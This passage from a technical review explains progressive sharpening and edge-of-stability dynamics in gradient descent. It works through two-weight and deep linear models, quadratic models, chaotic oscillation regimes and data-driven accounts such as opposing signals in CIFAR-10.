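The sharpness falls from 4 to 2 and then rises to 8. At the start the weights are so small that the Gauss–Newton part is almost zero, so the sharpness comes from the residual term, which shrinks along with the error. The Gauss–Newton part rises throughout, from 0 to 8. Halfway to the target, where the two Hessian eigenvalues are equal, the sharpness has a kink and the sharpening rate α jumps from −8 to 24. Proofs of sharpening often track the Gauss–Newton term or the NTK instead of the Hessian, and the table shows that the difference can matter while the error is still large.

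At a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold 2/η is 20. The sharpness stays well below it, and gradient descent converges. At 0.3 the threshold is 6.7, which the sharpness reaches at an output of about 3.56, before the fit is complete. Gradient descent then can't settle at any minimum, because uv = 4 there and the sharpness, u² + v², is at least 2uv = 8. The weights end up alternating between two points where the output is about 5.2 and 2.1, and the loss stops improving.

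*Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (Kalra, He and Barkeshli, 2023) analyses the same model with a hidden layer of any width. They found a critical learning rate above which every point of zero loss is unstable and training oscillates indefinitely. In the two-weight case this rate is 1/y, or 0.25 for y = 4.

### What the starting weights determine

Multiply u by some number c and divide v by c. The output does not change, so neither does the loss. The gradient must therefore be at right angles to the direction of this change, which at c = 1 is (u, −v). It follows that u² and v² change at the same speed under gradient flow, and their difference,

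C = u² − v²,

stays constant. This is the layer imbalance. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes such conserved quantities as instances of Noether's principle, by which a continuous symmetry of a system gives rise to a conserved quantity.

Once C is known, the output alone determines the Gauss–Newton curvature:

u² + v² = √(C² + 4(uv)²).

In this model, if the network's output starts near zero and the label is not zero, the right-hand side increases as the output moves toward the label, so the Gauss–Newton part must rise. If the label is zero, the output shrinks toward zero and the curvature shrinks with it. Kalra and colleagues note that their model shows no progressive sharpening in that case. The formula also gives a second way for curvature to dip early in training. If the output starts with the wrong sign, it must pass through zero to reach the label, so u² +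 v² first falls and then rises.

How far the sharpness rises depends on the size of the label compared with the starting weights. Take y = 4 again, with v = 0 and u = √C at the start:

| Imbalance C | Sharpness at the start | Sharpness at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 100.2 | 100.3 |

With u = 10, changing v by 0.4 is enough to fit the label, so the weights barely move and the curvature barely changes. Very wide networks under NTK scaling keep a constant sharpness for a similar reason. Kalra and colleagues saw something like this in fully connected ReLU networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with the squared loss. Networks with large initial weights did not reach the edge of stability even after the loss had fallen below 10⁻⁵. With a different weight scaling that lets the hidden layers change substantially even in wide networks, the sharpness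 rose from the start at small learning rates.

The table also shows that more imbalance means a sharper minimum. Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023) prove this for chains of single weights of any length in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*. If two chains have the same product, the less balanced one has the sharper minimum.

Gradient descent with finite steps does not conserve C exactly. In the two-weight model, each step multiplies C by 1 − η²r², so the imbalance shrinks slightly as long as the error is not too large. Kreisler and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of starting points and learning rates, no step of gradient descent raises the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current weights. This effect works against sharpening and disappears as the learning rate goes to zero.

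### Many examples

With only one example, the model cannot show how the data affect the rise. Yoo and colleagues kept the network almost as simple and allowed any dataset. The first layer of their model is a weight vector u with one entry per input number, and each later layer is a single weight:

f(x) = (x · u) · v₁ · v₂ · … · v_(D−1),

where D is the depth. They train it with the squared loss on N examples, whose inputs form the rows of a data matrix X.

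The theory needs a measure of how much weight it takes to fit the labels. Consider all weight vectors β of length 1 and the outputs Xβ they produce on the N examples. The length of the longest such output vector is σ₁, the largest singular value of X. Repeating this with weight vectors at right angles to those already used gives σ₂, σ₃ and so on, down to the last nonzero one, σᵣ. Each singular value belongs to one direction in the space of inputs and one pattern of outputs across the examples. Let dᵢ be the component of the labels along the i-th pattern. A single linear layer needs a weight of dᵢ/σᵢ to produce that component, so the shortest weight vector that fits all the labels has squared length

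Q = d₁²/σ₁² + d₂²/σ₂² + … + dᵣ²/σᵣ².

Yoo and colleagues call Q the dataset difficulty. It is large when the labels depend on directions in which the inputs vary little. It depends only on the data, including their units, so doubling all the labels quadruples Q.

Take two layers, so that D = 2 and there is a single later weight v. Here too gradient flow conserves the imbalance C = ‖u‖² − v², where ‖u‖ counts only the part of u that affects the outputs. Suppose training reaches zero loss. Then uv has to equal the shortest solution, so ‖u‖² = Q/v². Inserting this into the definition of C gives an equation for v² with one positive solution:

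v² = (√(C² + 4Q) − C)/2.

At zero loss the sharpness is the top eigenvalue of the NTK divided by N. The kernel has one part for each layer. The gradient with respect to u is v times the input, and it contributes v²XXᵀ. The gradient with respect to v is x · u, which equals the label divided by v, and it contributes yyᵀ/v², where y is the vector of labels. The top eigenvalues of these two matrices are σ₁²v² and ‖y‖²/v², so

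(σ₁²v² + d₁²/v²)/N ≤ S ≤ (σ₁²v² + ‖y‖²/v²)/N.

The starting weights determine C and the data determine everything else, so we can compute these bounds before training begins. In the example with two weights, σ₁ = 1, N = 1, Q = 16 and C = 0. Then v² = 4 and both bounds equal 8, the value in the table.

Yoo and colleagues computed these quantities for random sets of cat and dog pictures from CIFAR-10, labeled 1 and −1. Q averaged 0.22 for 100 pictures, 1.70 for 300 and 44.44 for 1,000. Adding examples to a set can only increase Q, because the shortest solution then has to satisfy more constraints. The ratio σ₁²/N is close to 785 at every size, so in this model larger datasets sharpen more because Q is larger.

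For datasets of 100, 300 and 1,000 pictures, the estimated sharpness at the start of training, averaged over random weights drawn with the usual variances, is at least about 262. The upper bound is only a few units higher. At the end of gradient flow, the average sharpness is at least 514 for 100 pictures, 1,141 for 300 and 5,325 for 1,000, so it rises about twofold for the smallest dataset and twentyfold for the largest. Larger networks show the same effect of dataset size.

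### When imbalance makes the minimum flatter

In the two-weight model, any imbalance between the weights makes the minimum sharper, whichever weight is larger. For the general model, Yoo and colleagues conclude that a larger C makes the minimum flatter. Comparing the two parts of the kernel reconciles these results.

The later weight v appears in both parts of the upper bound, (σ₁²v² + ‖y‖²/v²)/N. Making v smaller reduces the first part and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, which happens at the imbalance

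C̃ = σ₁Q/‖y‖ − ‖y‖/σ₁.

With a single example, Q is y²/σ₁² and C̃ is exactly zero, so the balanced solution is the flattest and any imbalance increases the curvature. On the cat and dog pictures, C̃ averages 6.0 for 100 examples, 47.4 for 300 and 1,246 for 1,000. Positive imbalances up to those values, with a long first-layer vector and a small v, make the minimum flatter. Negative imbalances make it sharper in both models.

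For 1,000 pictures, the upper bound is about 5,243 when the layers are balanced but only about 56 at C̃. The bounds differ because the pictures vary greatly along their strongest direction, which the labels hardly use. A large v amplifies that variation in the gradients with little benefit, so the flattest solution puts nearly all the weight into the first layer.

Gradient flow does not find this solution, because it cannot change C. Standard starting weights are nearly balanced, so C starts far below C̃, which is 1,246. Yoo and colleagues observed that C stayed far below C̃ throughout training, even with finite steps. C did rise slowly, and faster with small batches, and in this model that rise lowers the final sharpness.

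### Depth

For deeper networks Yoo and colleagues assume that all layers start balanced, with ‖u‖² equal to the square of every later weight. Gradient flow keeps them balanced. When the labels are fitted, the product of the D squared norms is Q, so each of them is Q^(1/D). The gradient of the first layer contains the product of the other D − 1 weights, whose square is Q^((D−1)/D). The contribution of the later layers to the top eigenvalue is at most (D−1)‖y‖²Q^(−1/D). On the cat and dog pictures that contribution, divided by N, is at most about 5.5, against hundreds or thousands for the first layer. Yoo and colleagues therefore drop it and predict a final sharpness of

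σ₁² Q^((D−1)/D) / N.

For the pictures this gives the following averages:

| Examples N | Difficulty Q | D = 2 | D = 3 | D = 4 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 365 | 283 | 249 | 231 |
| 300 | 1.70 | 1,017 | 1,111 | 1,161 | 1,193 |
| 1,000 | 44.44 | 5,243 | 9,876 | 13,555 | 16,391 |

The exponent (D−1)/D rises from one half toward 1 as layers are added, which makes the result larger if Q is above 1 and smaller if Q is below 1. A balanced network with Q below 1 fits the labels with every layer's norm below 1, so each added layer multiplies the first layer's gradient by another factor below 1. Depth therefore increases sharpening only when the fit requires weight norms above 1, as it does for most datasets of practical size.

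The prediction leaves out the later layers' contribution, which is not always small. In the two-weight example, it gives 4 but the true value is 8, because each layer contributes half. The approximation works for the images because their labels depend little on the strongest input direction.

### Tests on trained networks

Yoo and colleagues then trained ordinary fully connected networks, with 3 to 5 layers and 512 to 2,048 units per layer, by gradient flow until the loss was below 10⁻⁶. For each architecture, they drew 50 random two-class subsets from CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a collection of spoken words, and computed the correlation between predicted and actual final sharpness across the subsets. The correlation was 0.99 for a 5-layer linear network on 300 CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.81 for a 4-layer tanh network on 100 SVHN pictures.

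The table below covers the whole range of their settings and includes ELU and SiLU, two smoother variants of ReLU. The sharpness columns compare 3-layer and 5-layer networks of width 512 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Correlations, all settings | Final sharpness, N = 100 | Final sharpness, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | – | 283 → 231 | 1,111 → 1,193 |
| Linear | 0.96 to 1.00 | 495 → 468 | 1,471 → 1,871 |
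| tanh | 0.73 to 0.95 | 248 → 231 | 510 → 624 |
| ELU | 0.78 to 0.97 | 266 → 228 | 603 → 686 |
| SiLU | 0.60 to 0.94 | 97 → 62 | 236 → 203 |

These networks have hundreds of units per layer instead of the theory's one, their layers do not start balanced, and most of them are nonlinear. The theory still predicts the direction of the depth effect correctly for linear, tanh and ELU networks, which become flatter with depth at N = 100 and sharper at N = 300. It is wrong for SiLU at N = 300, where the deeper network ends up flatter although Q is above 1.

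The formula predicts the sharpness values themselves less accurately. The 5-layer SiLU network with 300 examples ends at about a sixth of the predicted sharpness, and the linear one ends at more than one and a half times the prediction. A high correlation means the formula ranks datasets well for a fixed architecture. All 50 subsets come from the same two classes and have the same size, so they differ only moderately. The prediction includes σ₁²/N, which also scales the initial sharpness, so part of the correlation may not come from Q.

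The formula gives the sharpness only at the end of gradient flow, so one can use it to predict that a gradient descent run will cross the threshold, but not when or at what loss. It also requires the squared loss and a fit that reaches zero loss.

### Networks of any width

*Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (Marion and Chizat, 2024) compares the minimum that gradient flow finds with all the other minima, for linear networks with wider layers, D weight matrices and a single output. Multiplying one matrix by c and dividing the next by c leaves the output unchanged, but the sharpness increases without limit as c grows, so there is no sharpest minimum.

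There is a limit in the other direction. Let w* be the shortest weight vector that solves the regression problem, so that ‖w*‖² equals Q when the labels can be fitted exactly. Let a be the average squared input along the direction of w*. Marion and Chizat prove that the sharpness at any minimum is at least

D · a · ‖w*‖^(2 − 2/D).

Their loss has no factor ½, so their formula has an extra factor of 2. For the two-weight model with y = 4, the bound is 2 · 1 · 4 = 8, the value found above. Gradient descent cannot converge to any minimum if the learning rate is too large for even the flattest one. In their experiments, training succeeded over a wide range of initial weight scales when the learning rate was below roughly this limit. Some successful runs started with sharpness far above 2/η.

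The bound grows in proportion to depth, whereas the prediction of Yoo and colleagues levels off at σ₁²Q/N. These results are compatible because the bound corresponds to the part of the kernel that Yoo and colleagues drop. On the 1,000 cat and dog pictures, the bound is about 0.3 for two layers, compared with a predicted sharpness of 5,243 for the balanced solution. The part that grows with depth would match the prediction only at around 35,000 layers. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the two parts are of similar size even in shallow networks, and the dependence on depth is clear.

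Marion and Chizat next follow gradient flow from small starting weights. Gradient flow conserves a matrix of differences between successive layers, not just one number, so these differences all stay small if the weights start small. Every layer therefore ends up with nearly the same norm and with one dominant direction, which lines up with that of the next layer. This partly justifies assuming balanced layers, at least for small starting weights.

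The final sharpness is then at most 4Λ/λ times the lowest possible sharpness, where Λ and λ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix. The theorem requires this matrix to have no zero eigenvalues, which rules out datasets with fewer examples than input dimensions, such as the cat and dog sets. When the data vary far more in some directions than in others, Λ/λ is large and the guarantee is weak. Marion and Chizat prove a similar bound for linear networks whose layers start close to the identity matrix, as in networks with shortcut connections.

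Marion and Chizat's result about flat minima also implies sharpening. With three or more layers, every second derivative of the output contains at least one weight, so the initial sharpness approaches zero as the starting weights do. This is not true with two layers, as the starting value of 4 in the two-weight model shows. The final sharpness has a lower limit that depends on the data and the depth, so if the starting weights are small enough, the sharpness must rise during training. Marion and Chizat do not claim that it rises steadily.

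### The output layer as an indicator

Most networks are not linear, but almost all of them end in a linear layer. Li, Wang and Li (2022), in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*, use this to extend the argument. Write the output as f(x) = A · h(x), where A is the weight vector of the last layer and h(x) is the list of values that the earlier layers pass to it. For the squared loss, gradient flow gives

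d‖A‖²/dt = −(2/N) Σᵢ rᵢ fᵢ,

where rᵢ is the error on example i and fᵢ is the output. The formula is exact for any network with this last layer, however complicated h is. In the two-weight model it reduces to the equation for v².

When the outputs have the right sign but fall short of the labels, the sum of rᵢfᵢ is negative and ‖A‖² grows. Li and colleagues prove that the sum stays negative throughout the rise under the simplifying assumptions that the outputs start at zero, training follows gradient flow and the eigenvectors of the NTK stay fixed. The component of the outputs along each eigenvector then moves from zero toward that of the labels without overshooting. They also prove the result when the eigenvectors move slowly enough.

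Li and colleagues need a second step to link the norm of A to the sharpness. The gradients of the earlier layers contain A as a factor, so a larger A should make those layers' part of the kernel larger. In the experiments, this part accounted for nearly all of the top eigenvalue. Li and colleagues trained linear, fully connected and convolutional networks and an 18-layer ResNet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The norm of A and the sharpness moved in the same direction most of the time, especially during the first rise and the first few oscillations. For nonlinear networks, however, they assume this link and do not derive it.

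A stronger result holds for two-layer linear networks. If the network is wide enough and the inputs and labels meet certain conditions, the top eigenvalue of the kernel increases at every step until the error is small or the eigenvalue passes 1/η, half the stability threshold. One condition is that the inputs have a direction whose eigenvalue is at least twice the next largest. The result is about the kernel's top eigenvalue, not the Hessian's.

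An experiment by Li and colleagues anticipated the idea of dataset difficulty. They trained a two-layer linear network on 500 random inputs with the same mean and covariance as CIFAR-10 images, using a learning rate small enough to avoid the edge of stability. The sharpness rose relatively little when the labels lined up with the strongest pattern in the inputs, and much more when they lined up with the 400th strongest. In terms of Q, both sets of labels have the same d², but it is divided by a much smaller σ² for the second set. They attributed the difference to training time, because labels that are easy to learn leave less time for the sharpness to grow.

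The norm of A is a poor indicator of the sharpness later in training. At the edge of stability, the norm can keep rising for long stretches while the sharpness hovers around 2/η. The sharpness also oscillates faster than the norm in some networks, and late in training the two often move in opposite directions. Li and colleagues also found mismatches when the norm was about to change direction. The norm is barely changing at those moments, so changes in the earlier layers can determine whether the sharpness rises or falls. Li and colleagues conclude that a full account has to include those layers.

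Differences between layers are also conserved in some nonlinear networks. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output, so the argument from the two-weight model applies to each unit separately. Under gradient flow, the squared norms of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights rise and fall together. Tanh units lack this rescaling symmetry. Even for ReLU, the conservation law only relates the sizes of the weights, while the sharpness also depends on which units are active on which examples.

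## Solvable models that sharpen without being deep networks

The two-weight model sharpens because its output is a product of weights, which has nonzero second derivatives. Many functions that aren't networks also have nonzero second derivatives. To find out whether they sharpen too, Agarwala and colleagues studied models that are quadratic in their weights, the simplest step beyond linear models, whose kernel stays constant. A quadratic model needs no layers or activation functions. It can be studied on its own or as the second-order expansion of a more complicated network.

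### A quadratic model with one output

Take one example with label y and the output f(θ) = ½θᵀBθ, where B is a fixed symmetric matrix. The error is r = f − y and the loss is r²/2. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of B, with eigenvalues ωᵢ, the gradient of the output has the components ωᵢθᵢ. With one example the NTK is a single number K, the squared length of that gradient. It has one part per eigenvector:

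K = K₁ + K₂ + …, where Kᵢ = (ωᵢθᵢ)².

Gradient flow changes the error and the kernel together:

dr/dt = −Kr

dKᵢ/dt = −2rωᵢKᵢ.

A larger kernel makes the error shrink faster, and the error determines which parts of the kernel grow. While the output is below the label, r is negative, so the parts with positive eigenvalues grow and those with negative eigenvalues shrink. While the output is above the label, the reverse happens. The whole kernel changes at the rate

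dK/dt = −2r(ω₁K₁ + ω₂K₂ + …).

In the two-weight model the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the sum in brackets is 2uv, twice the output.

Agarwala and colleagues illustrate the general case with eigenvalues 1 and −0.1 and label 0, so the output is ½(θ₁² − 0.1θ₂²). From θ = (0.5, 5), the error starts at −1.125, and gradient flow raises K from 0.5 to 2.2. From θ = (3, 1), the error starts at 4.45, and K falls from 9.0 to 0.17.

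From some initializations, the model sharpens whatever the sign of the error. Suppose the eigenvalues are ω and −ω, and K₁ and K₂ start equal. Then either K₁ or K₂ grows by the same factor by which the other shrinks, so their sum increases. If both start at 1 and the factor is 3, the sum rises from 2 to 3⅓.

### Settling just below 2/η

With a finite learning rate, each step multiplies Kᵢ by (1 − ηrωᵢ)², and the error becomes

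rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − ηKrₜ + ½η²rₜ²(ω₁K₁ + ω₂K₂ + …).

Whether K can settle near 2/η depends on the eigenvalues. If they are 1 and −1 and the label is 0, each step changes K by ηr²(ηK − 4), so K falls while it is below 4/η, and training diverges if K is above 4/η. *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks* (2022) analyses catapults of this kind on a single example, at learning rates between 2/K₀ and 4/K₀, where K₀ is the initial kernel. If the label is not 0, K rises from some initializations, but Agarwala and colleagues found none that began far from 2/η and converged close to it.

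They did find such starting weights with the eigenvalues 1 and −ε, where ε is small and the label is again 0. They prove that for small enough ε, and for some region of starting weights and range of learning rates, the error goes to zero and the kernel ends between 2/η − δ and 2/η, where δ is at most proportional to ε. At zero error the kernel equals the sharpness, so the same bounds hold for the final sharpness.

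To find the final value, they follow every second step, because the error changes sign at each one. Write x = ηr. For each small x there is a value of ηK near 2 at which the error returns to itself after two steps. Let s be the distance of ηK from that value. For small ε, two steps change x by about 2sx and s by about −8sx² − 4εx². The change in s vanishes at s = −ε/2. As long as x² is much larger than ε, s settles there quickly, and from then on x shrinks by a fraction ε every two steps. When x reaches zero, the kernel is

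K = (2 − ε/2)/η.

In the simulations ε was 0.005, which puts the final kernel 0.125% below the threshold.

The proof applies to weights with small error and a kernel already slightly above 2/η, so it explains how training settles at the threshold, but the climb from farther away appears only in the simulations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, call the paper's result on sharpening only "loosely related" to the phenomenon.

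### Random second derivatives

The general version of the model has D outputs and P weights, and each output is a quadratic function of the weights with its own matrix Bᵢ of second derivatives. Let r be the vector of errors, J the matrix of output gradients, and B(a, b) the list of numbers aᵀBᵢb. The updates are

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − ηJJᵀrₜ + ½η²B(Jᵀrₜ, Jᵀrₜ)

Jₜ₊₁ = J − ηB(Jᵀrₜ, ·).

Let λ be the top eigenvalue of the kernel JJᵀ, v its unit eigenvector, and Bᵥ the sum of the matrices Bᵢ weighted by the entries of v. Under gradient flow,

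dλ/dt = −2(Jᵀr)ᵀBᵥ(Jᵀv).

Agarwala and colleagues drew the initial errors, gradients and second derivatives at random, so their model had no network-like structure. Reversing the sign of every error reverses the sign of dλ/dt, and both signs are equally likely in their setup, so λ initially rises in half of the starts and falls in the other half, with an average rate of zero. But they prove that, when D and P are large, the average second derivative of λ at the start is positive and increases with the variance of the errors. On average, λ therefore starts level and curves upward, much as in the example with two equal parts. The proof covers only the first moment of training.

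In experiments with 60 outputs, 120 weights and η = 1, larger initial errors led to a larger final λ. Once the errors were large enough for the η² term to matter, λ settled near 2/η and the loss fell unevenly to zero. Agarwala and colleagues also varied D, P and the sizes of the initial errors and gradients, with 100 random starts for each combination of sizes. Runs with intermediate errors tended to end near 2/η, and runs with both large errors and large gradients diverged. Settling near 2/η requires errors of a suitable size but no particular arrangement of the second derivatives.

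To test how well a quadratic model describes a real network, Agarwala and colleagues took a fully connected network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 and replaced its outputs with their second-order expansion in the weights. The loss is then quartic, so its curvature can still change. An expansion around the initial weights matched λ early in training but did not reproduce the sharpening. An expansion around weights from later in training reproduced the first crossing of 2/η but got the period and size of the subsequent oscillations wrong.

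In a larger network on 5,000 images, the second derivatives along the top eigenvector changed little between steps 3,200 and 3,900, around the time the edge of stability began. Constant second derivatives may therefore describe that short stretch fairly well, but the failed expansion suggests that the second derivatives have to change over the whole rise.

### Fixed points of the two-layer linear model

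Kalra and colleagues give up the freedom to choose B at random and get a complete picture in return. Their two-layer linear network trained on one example is itself a quadratic model. For an input of length 1, a label y > 0 and a weight scaling that lets the hidden layer change substantially at any width, the updates are

rₜ₊₁ = r(1 − ηK + η²rf)

Kₜ₊₁ = K − 4ηrf + η²r²K,

where f = r + y is the output and all quantities on the right are those at step t. The error and the kernel at one step determine both at the next, whatever the width. For small η the kernel rises when rf is negative, which means that the output lies between zero and the label.

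Three kinds of fixed point organize the motion:

- **Zero error.** K can have any value from 2y upward, and the point is stable if K is below 2/η.
- **All weights zero.** Here r = −y and K = 0. This is a saddle, which training approaches along one direction and leaves along another.
- **Error −2/η or 2/η, with a matching kernel.** At these two unstable points each step reverses the sign of every weight, so the output and the kernel stay the same.

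If the output starts with the wrong sign, the saddle adds a plateau to the early dip. With y = 4, a single hidden unit, and weights 1 and −0.9, the output starts at −0.9 and K at 1.81. Under gradient flow the weights move toward the saddle, and K falls to 0.19 as the output passes through zero. Gradients are small near the saddle, so K stays low for a while before the weights leave along the unstable direction and K rises to 8.0. This reproduces the early fall, plateau and sharpening that Kalra and colleagues saw in real networks.

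If the output starts above the label, K also falls, and at small learning rates training stops at a nearby point of zero error. If it starts between zero and the label, K rises from the beginning. Wide networks with the scaling used here start with outputs close to zero, just above the saddle, so they skip the early reduction.

Real networks also have a saddle at zero weights. If training passes near it, the weight norm and the sharpness should fall and then rise together. Kalra and colleagues found this pattern in three-layer ReLU networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and report similar correlations in convolutional networks and ResNets. They use K as a proxy for the sharpness throughout. In the model, K and the sharpness change similarly, except that the sharpness of wide networks can spike in the first few steps while K does not.

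### Oscillation and chaos

Above the critical learning rate 1/y, no point of zero error is stable, and training approaches the line K = 2f, where the layers are balanced. With one hidden unit the two weights are equal there, and a single number w describes them both:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηwₜ(wₜ² − y).

The product ηy determines how this map behaves. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, computed the thresholds of ηy, which for y = 4 correspond to the following learning rates.

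| ηy | η for y = 4 | Behavior on the balanced line |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | below 0.25 | converges to zero error |
| 1 to 1.236 | 0.25 to 0.309 | alternates between two outputs |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | 0.309 to 0.326 | cycles of 4, 8, 16 and more outputs |
| 1.302 to 2 | 0.326 to 0.5 | chaos, interrupted by ranges with regular cycles |
| above 2 | above 0.5 | diverges from almost every start |

*From Stability to Chaos* (2023) identifies five phases of behavior in models that reduce to a cubic map like this one: monotonic, catapult, periodic, chaotic and divergent.

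Hofmann proves that the two points of the simplest cycle always lie on opposite sides of the stability threshold. In the earlier run with y = 4 and η = 0.3, the threshold is 6.7 and the sharpness alternates between 11.6 and 2.4. These swings are far larger than the tiny excess over 2/η that Cohen and colleagues measured with the squared loss. The model has only one example to fit, so it cannot make progress in other directions while it oscillates.

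Kalra and colleagues looked for the same route to chaos in two-layer linear networks trained on many examples. On 5,000 random examples, the sharpness went through period doublings as the learning rate increased. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, it filled dense bands instead. Random inputs whose singular values decay as a power law also produced dense bands, so the distribution of the inputs' singular values seems to matter. Nonlinear networks produced dense bands even on synthetic tasks where linear networks showed period doublings.

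### Trajectories that align on one curve

Song and Yun (2023), in *Trajectory Alignment*, analyse training with losses that grow at most linearly for large errors. One example is the log-cosh loss, ℓ(r) = log(cosh r), which is close to r²/2 near zero. They follow the error r and the ratio

q = (2/η)/K,

which is below 1 when the kernel is above the stability threshold. Let ρ(r) = ℓ′(r)/r. This function equals 1 at r = 0 and falls toward zero on both sides. For small η, a step of gradient descent gives approximately

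rₜ₊₁ = rₜ(1 − 2ρ(rₜ)/q).

If ρ(r) = q, the bracket is −1 and the error alternates between r and −r. The oscillation grows if ρ(r) > q and shrinks if ρ(r) < q. Runs from different starting weights therefore move quickly to the same curve, q = ρ(r), then follow it slowly toward r = 0 and q = 1, where the kernel is 2/η.

Along this curve the kernel falls toward the threshold from above while the sharpness rises toward it from below. The two differ because the Gauss–Newton term now contains the factor ℓ″(r), the curvature of the loss with respect to the output, and this factor grows as the error shrinks. For the log-cosh loss at η = 0.01, with a threshold of 200, the values on the curve are:

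| Size of the error | Kernel K | ℓ″(r) | Sharpness, about ℓ″(r)K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 263 | 0.42 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 216 | 0.79 | 170 |
| 0.1 | 200.7 | 0.99 | 198.7 |
| 0 | 200 | 1 | 200 |

Song and Yun prove that the sharpness predicted by the curve increases at every step. After a short initial phase, whose length grows only like log(1/η), the true sharpness stays within about 1 of the prediction. The slow phase takes at least on the order of 1/η² steps, and the sharpness ends at

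2/η − η/|ρ″(0)|,

up to a much smaller correction. For the log-cosh loss this is 2/η − 1.5η, or 199.985 in the example.

Song and Yun's theorem covers two-layer linear networks of any width trained on one example with label 0. It requires a small learning rate, a loss that meets several shape conditions, and an initial error of at most 1. The kernel must start above 2/η by a fixed margin but below 4/η. Song and Yun point out that the sharpness in their theorem rises while the weights oscillate, whereas Cohen and colleagues saw it rise before any oscillation.

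Song and Yun prove that if the kernel starts below the threshold, the final sharpness is slightly below the initial kernel value K₀. The sharpness can still rise, because ℓ″ increases. With the log-cosh loss and an initial error of 1, for example, the sharpness starts at roughly 0.42K₀. This growth comes from the loss function, as it does for the logistic loss with a single weight.

With the squared loss, ρ(r) is 1 everywhere, so the argument fails. Song and Yun recover the same results for a single nonlinear neuron with loss ½(b·tanh a)², where a and b are its weights. For this neuron, the final sharpness is about 2/η − 0.75.

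In Song and Yun's experiments with one training example, tanh networks of width 256 aligned clearly on the predicted curve, while networks of width 64 did not. When they trained networks on 50 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, runs from different initializations also aligned with one another, but on a different curve, for which they have no formula.

Later extensions also begin at the threshold. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) proves convergence for a wider class of losses of a product of two weights, including binary cross-entropy, when the sharpness starts at or slightly above 2/η. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) extends the approach to overparameterized networks and finds that the oscillating weights drift toward lower sharpness. Both results help explain why training can remain stable at 2/η, but not how the sharpness gets there.

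### Where the sign of α comes from

In the two-layer linear model, the sign of the sharpening rate α can be derived from the updates, at least for the kernel. Under gradient flow, the kernel rises if and only if the output lies between zero and the label. Networks with small random weights usually meet this condition because their outputs start near zero. The result requires a single training example. With several, the kernel is a matrix, and one error and one kernel value no longer determine the next step. Yoo and colleagues analyze a full dataset by using one unit per layer.

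The random quadratic model is much more general, but it constrains the sign of α less. At the start, α is as likely to be negative as positive, and sharpness curves upward only on average. Real networks sharpen far more reliably than that, so their second derivatives and errors are probably not independent. They clearly depend on each other in a two-layer linear network, where the output itself sets the sign of α.

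In Song and Yun's theorem, the assumed shape of the loss determines whether sharpness rises or falls. With label 0 and the squared loss, the kernel of the same linear network could only fall. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* also relies on the loss, and its proof requires initial weights tuned so that the network's scores come close to zero after a chosen number of steps.

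Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that sharpness can rise from below 2/η in a network with one hidden unit and two inputs, trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. One input determines the label and varies little, while the other is irrelevant and varies a lot. The output weight multiplies both, so as it grows to fit the label, it also amplifies the irrelevant input. The sharpness is close to the variance of the irrelevant input times the square of the output weight. From suitable starting weights, the output weight increases at every step until the sharpness has passed 2.37/η, then decreases until the sharpness is back near 2/η.

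The proof requires an upper bound on the weight of the input that is unrelated to the label, and an initial sharpness of at least 1.1/η, just over half the 2/η threshold. Under these conditions, the sign of α follows from the model, and the size of the rise in sharpness depends on the unrelated input.

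## Explanations that start from the data

In the previous section's two-input model, the sharpness depends on an input unrelated to the label. Photographs contain similar inputs, such as background color, which accounts for much of the variation among CIFAR-10 images but does not determine what they show. Three accounts trace the growth of the sharpness to properties of the training examples: features shared by examples with different labels, large irrelevant inputs, and labels that differ between similar inputs.

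### Groups that pull in opposite directions

In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and recorded the loss on every image. They picked out the images whose loss rose or fell the most after a given step and sorted them into groups by eye. The groups came in pairs that shared a conspicuous feature but had different labels. One pair was planes against a bright blue sky and other things against the same kind of sky, and another was cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights.

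Rosenfeld and Risteski call such features opposing signals. Each is large enough to dominate the network's output, and a step that lowers the loss on one group of examples usually raises it on the other.

One explanation of progressive sharpening starts with images that share a feature but have different labels, such as planes and birds against the sky. A network with random weights cannot distinguish planes from birds, but it already responds to a large patch of blue. The quickest way to lower the loss is therefore to give every image with sky a probability of "plane" equal to the fraction of such images that show one. The weights soon settle where the gradients from the two groups cancel. This point is on the floor of a narrow valley, because moving either way along the direction that links sky to planes sharply raises the loss on one of the groups.

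Training then continues along the valley floor as the network amplifies the features that help it fit the labels. This also amplifies its response to the sky, so the same small change in the weights now changes the outputs on sky images more. The valley walls become steeper, so the curvature rises. When the curvature passes 2/η, the weights start to bounce between the walls, and the losses on the two groups rise and fall in alternation until the overall loss spikes.

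To test this picture, Rosenfeld and Risteski passed a plain sky-colored square through the ResNet during training. The feature norm (the length of the vector that the last layer receives) grew rapidly at first. The predicted probabilities then swung back and forth, mostly toward and away from "plane", and later the feature norm slowly declined. They also trained an 11-layer VGG twice, once with a very small learning rate to approximate gradient flow and once with a learning rate of 0.1. The two runs were very similar up to the edge of stability. After that, the feature norm kept growing in the small-learning-rate run but slowly declined in the other, so its growth does not depend on oscillation.

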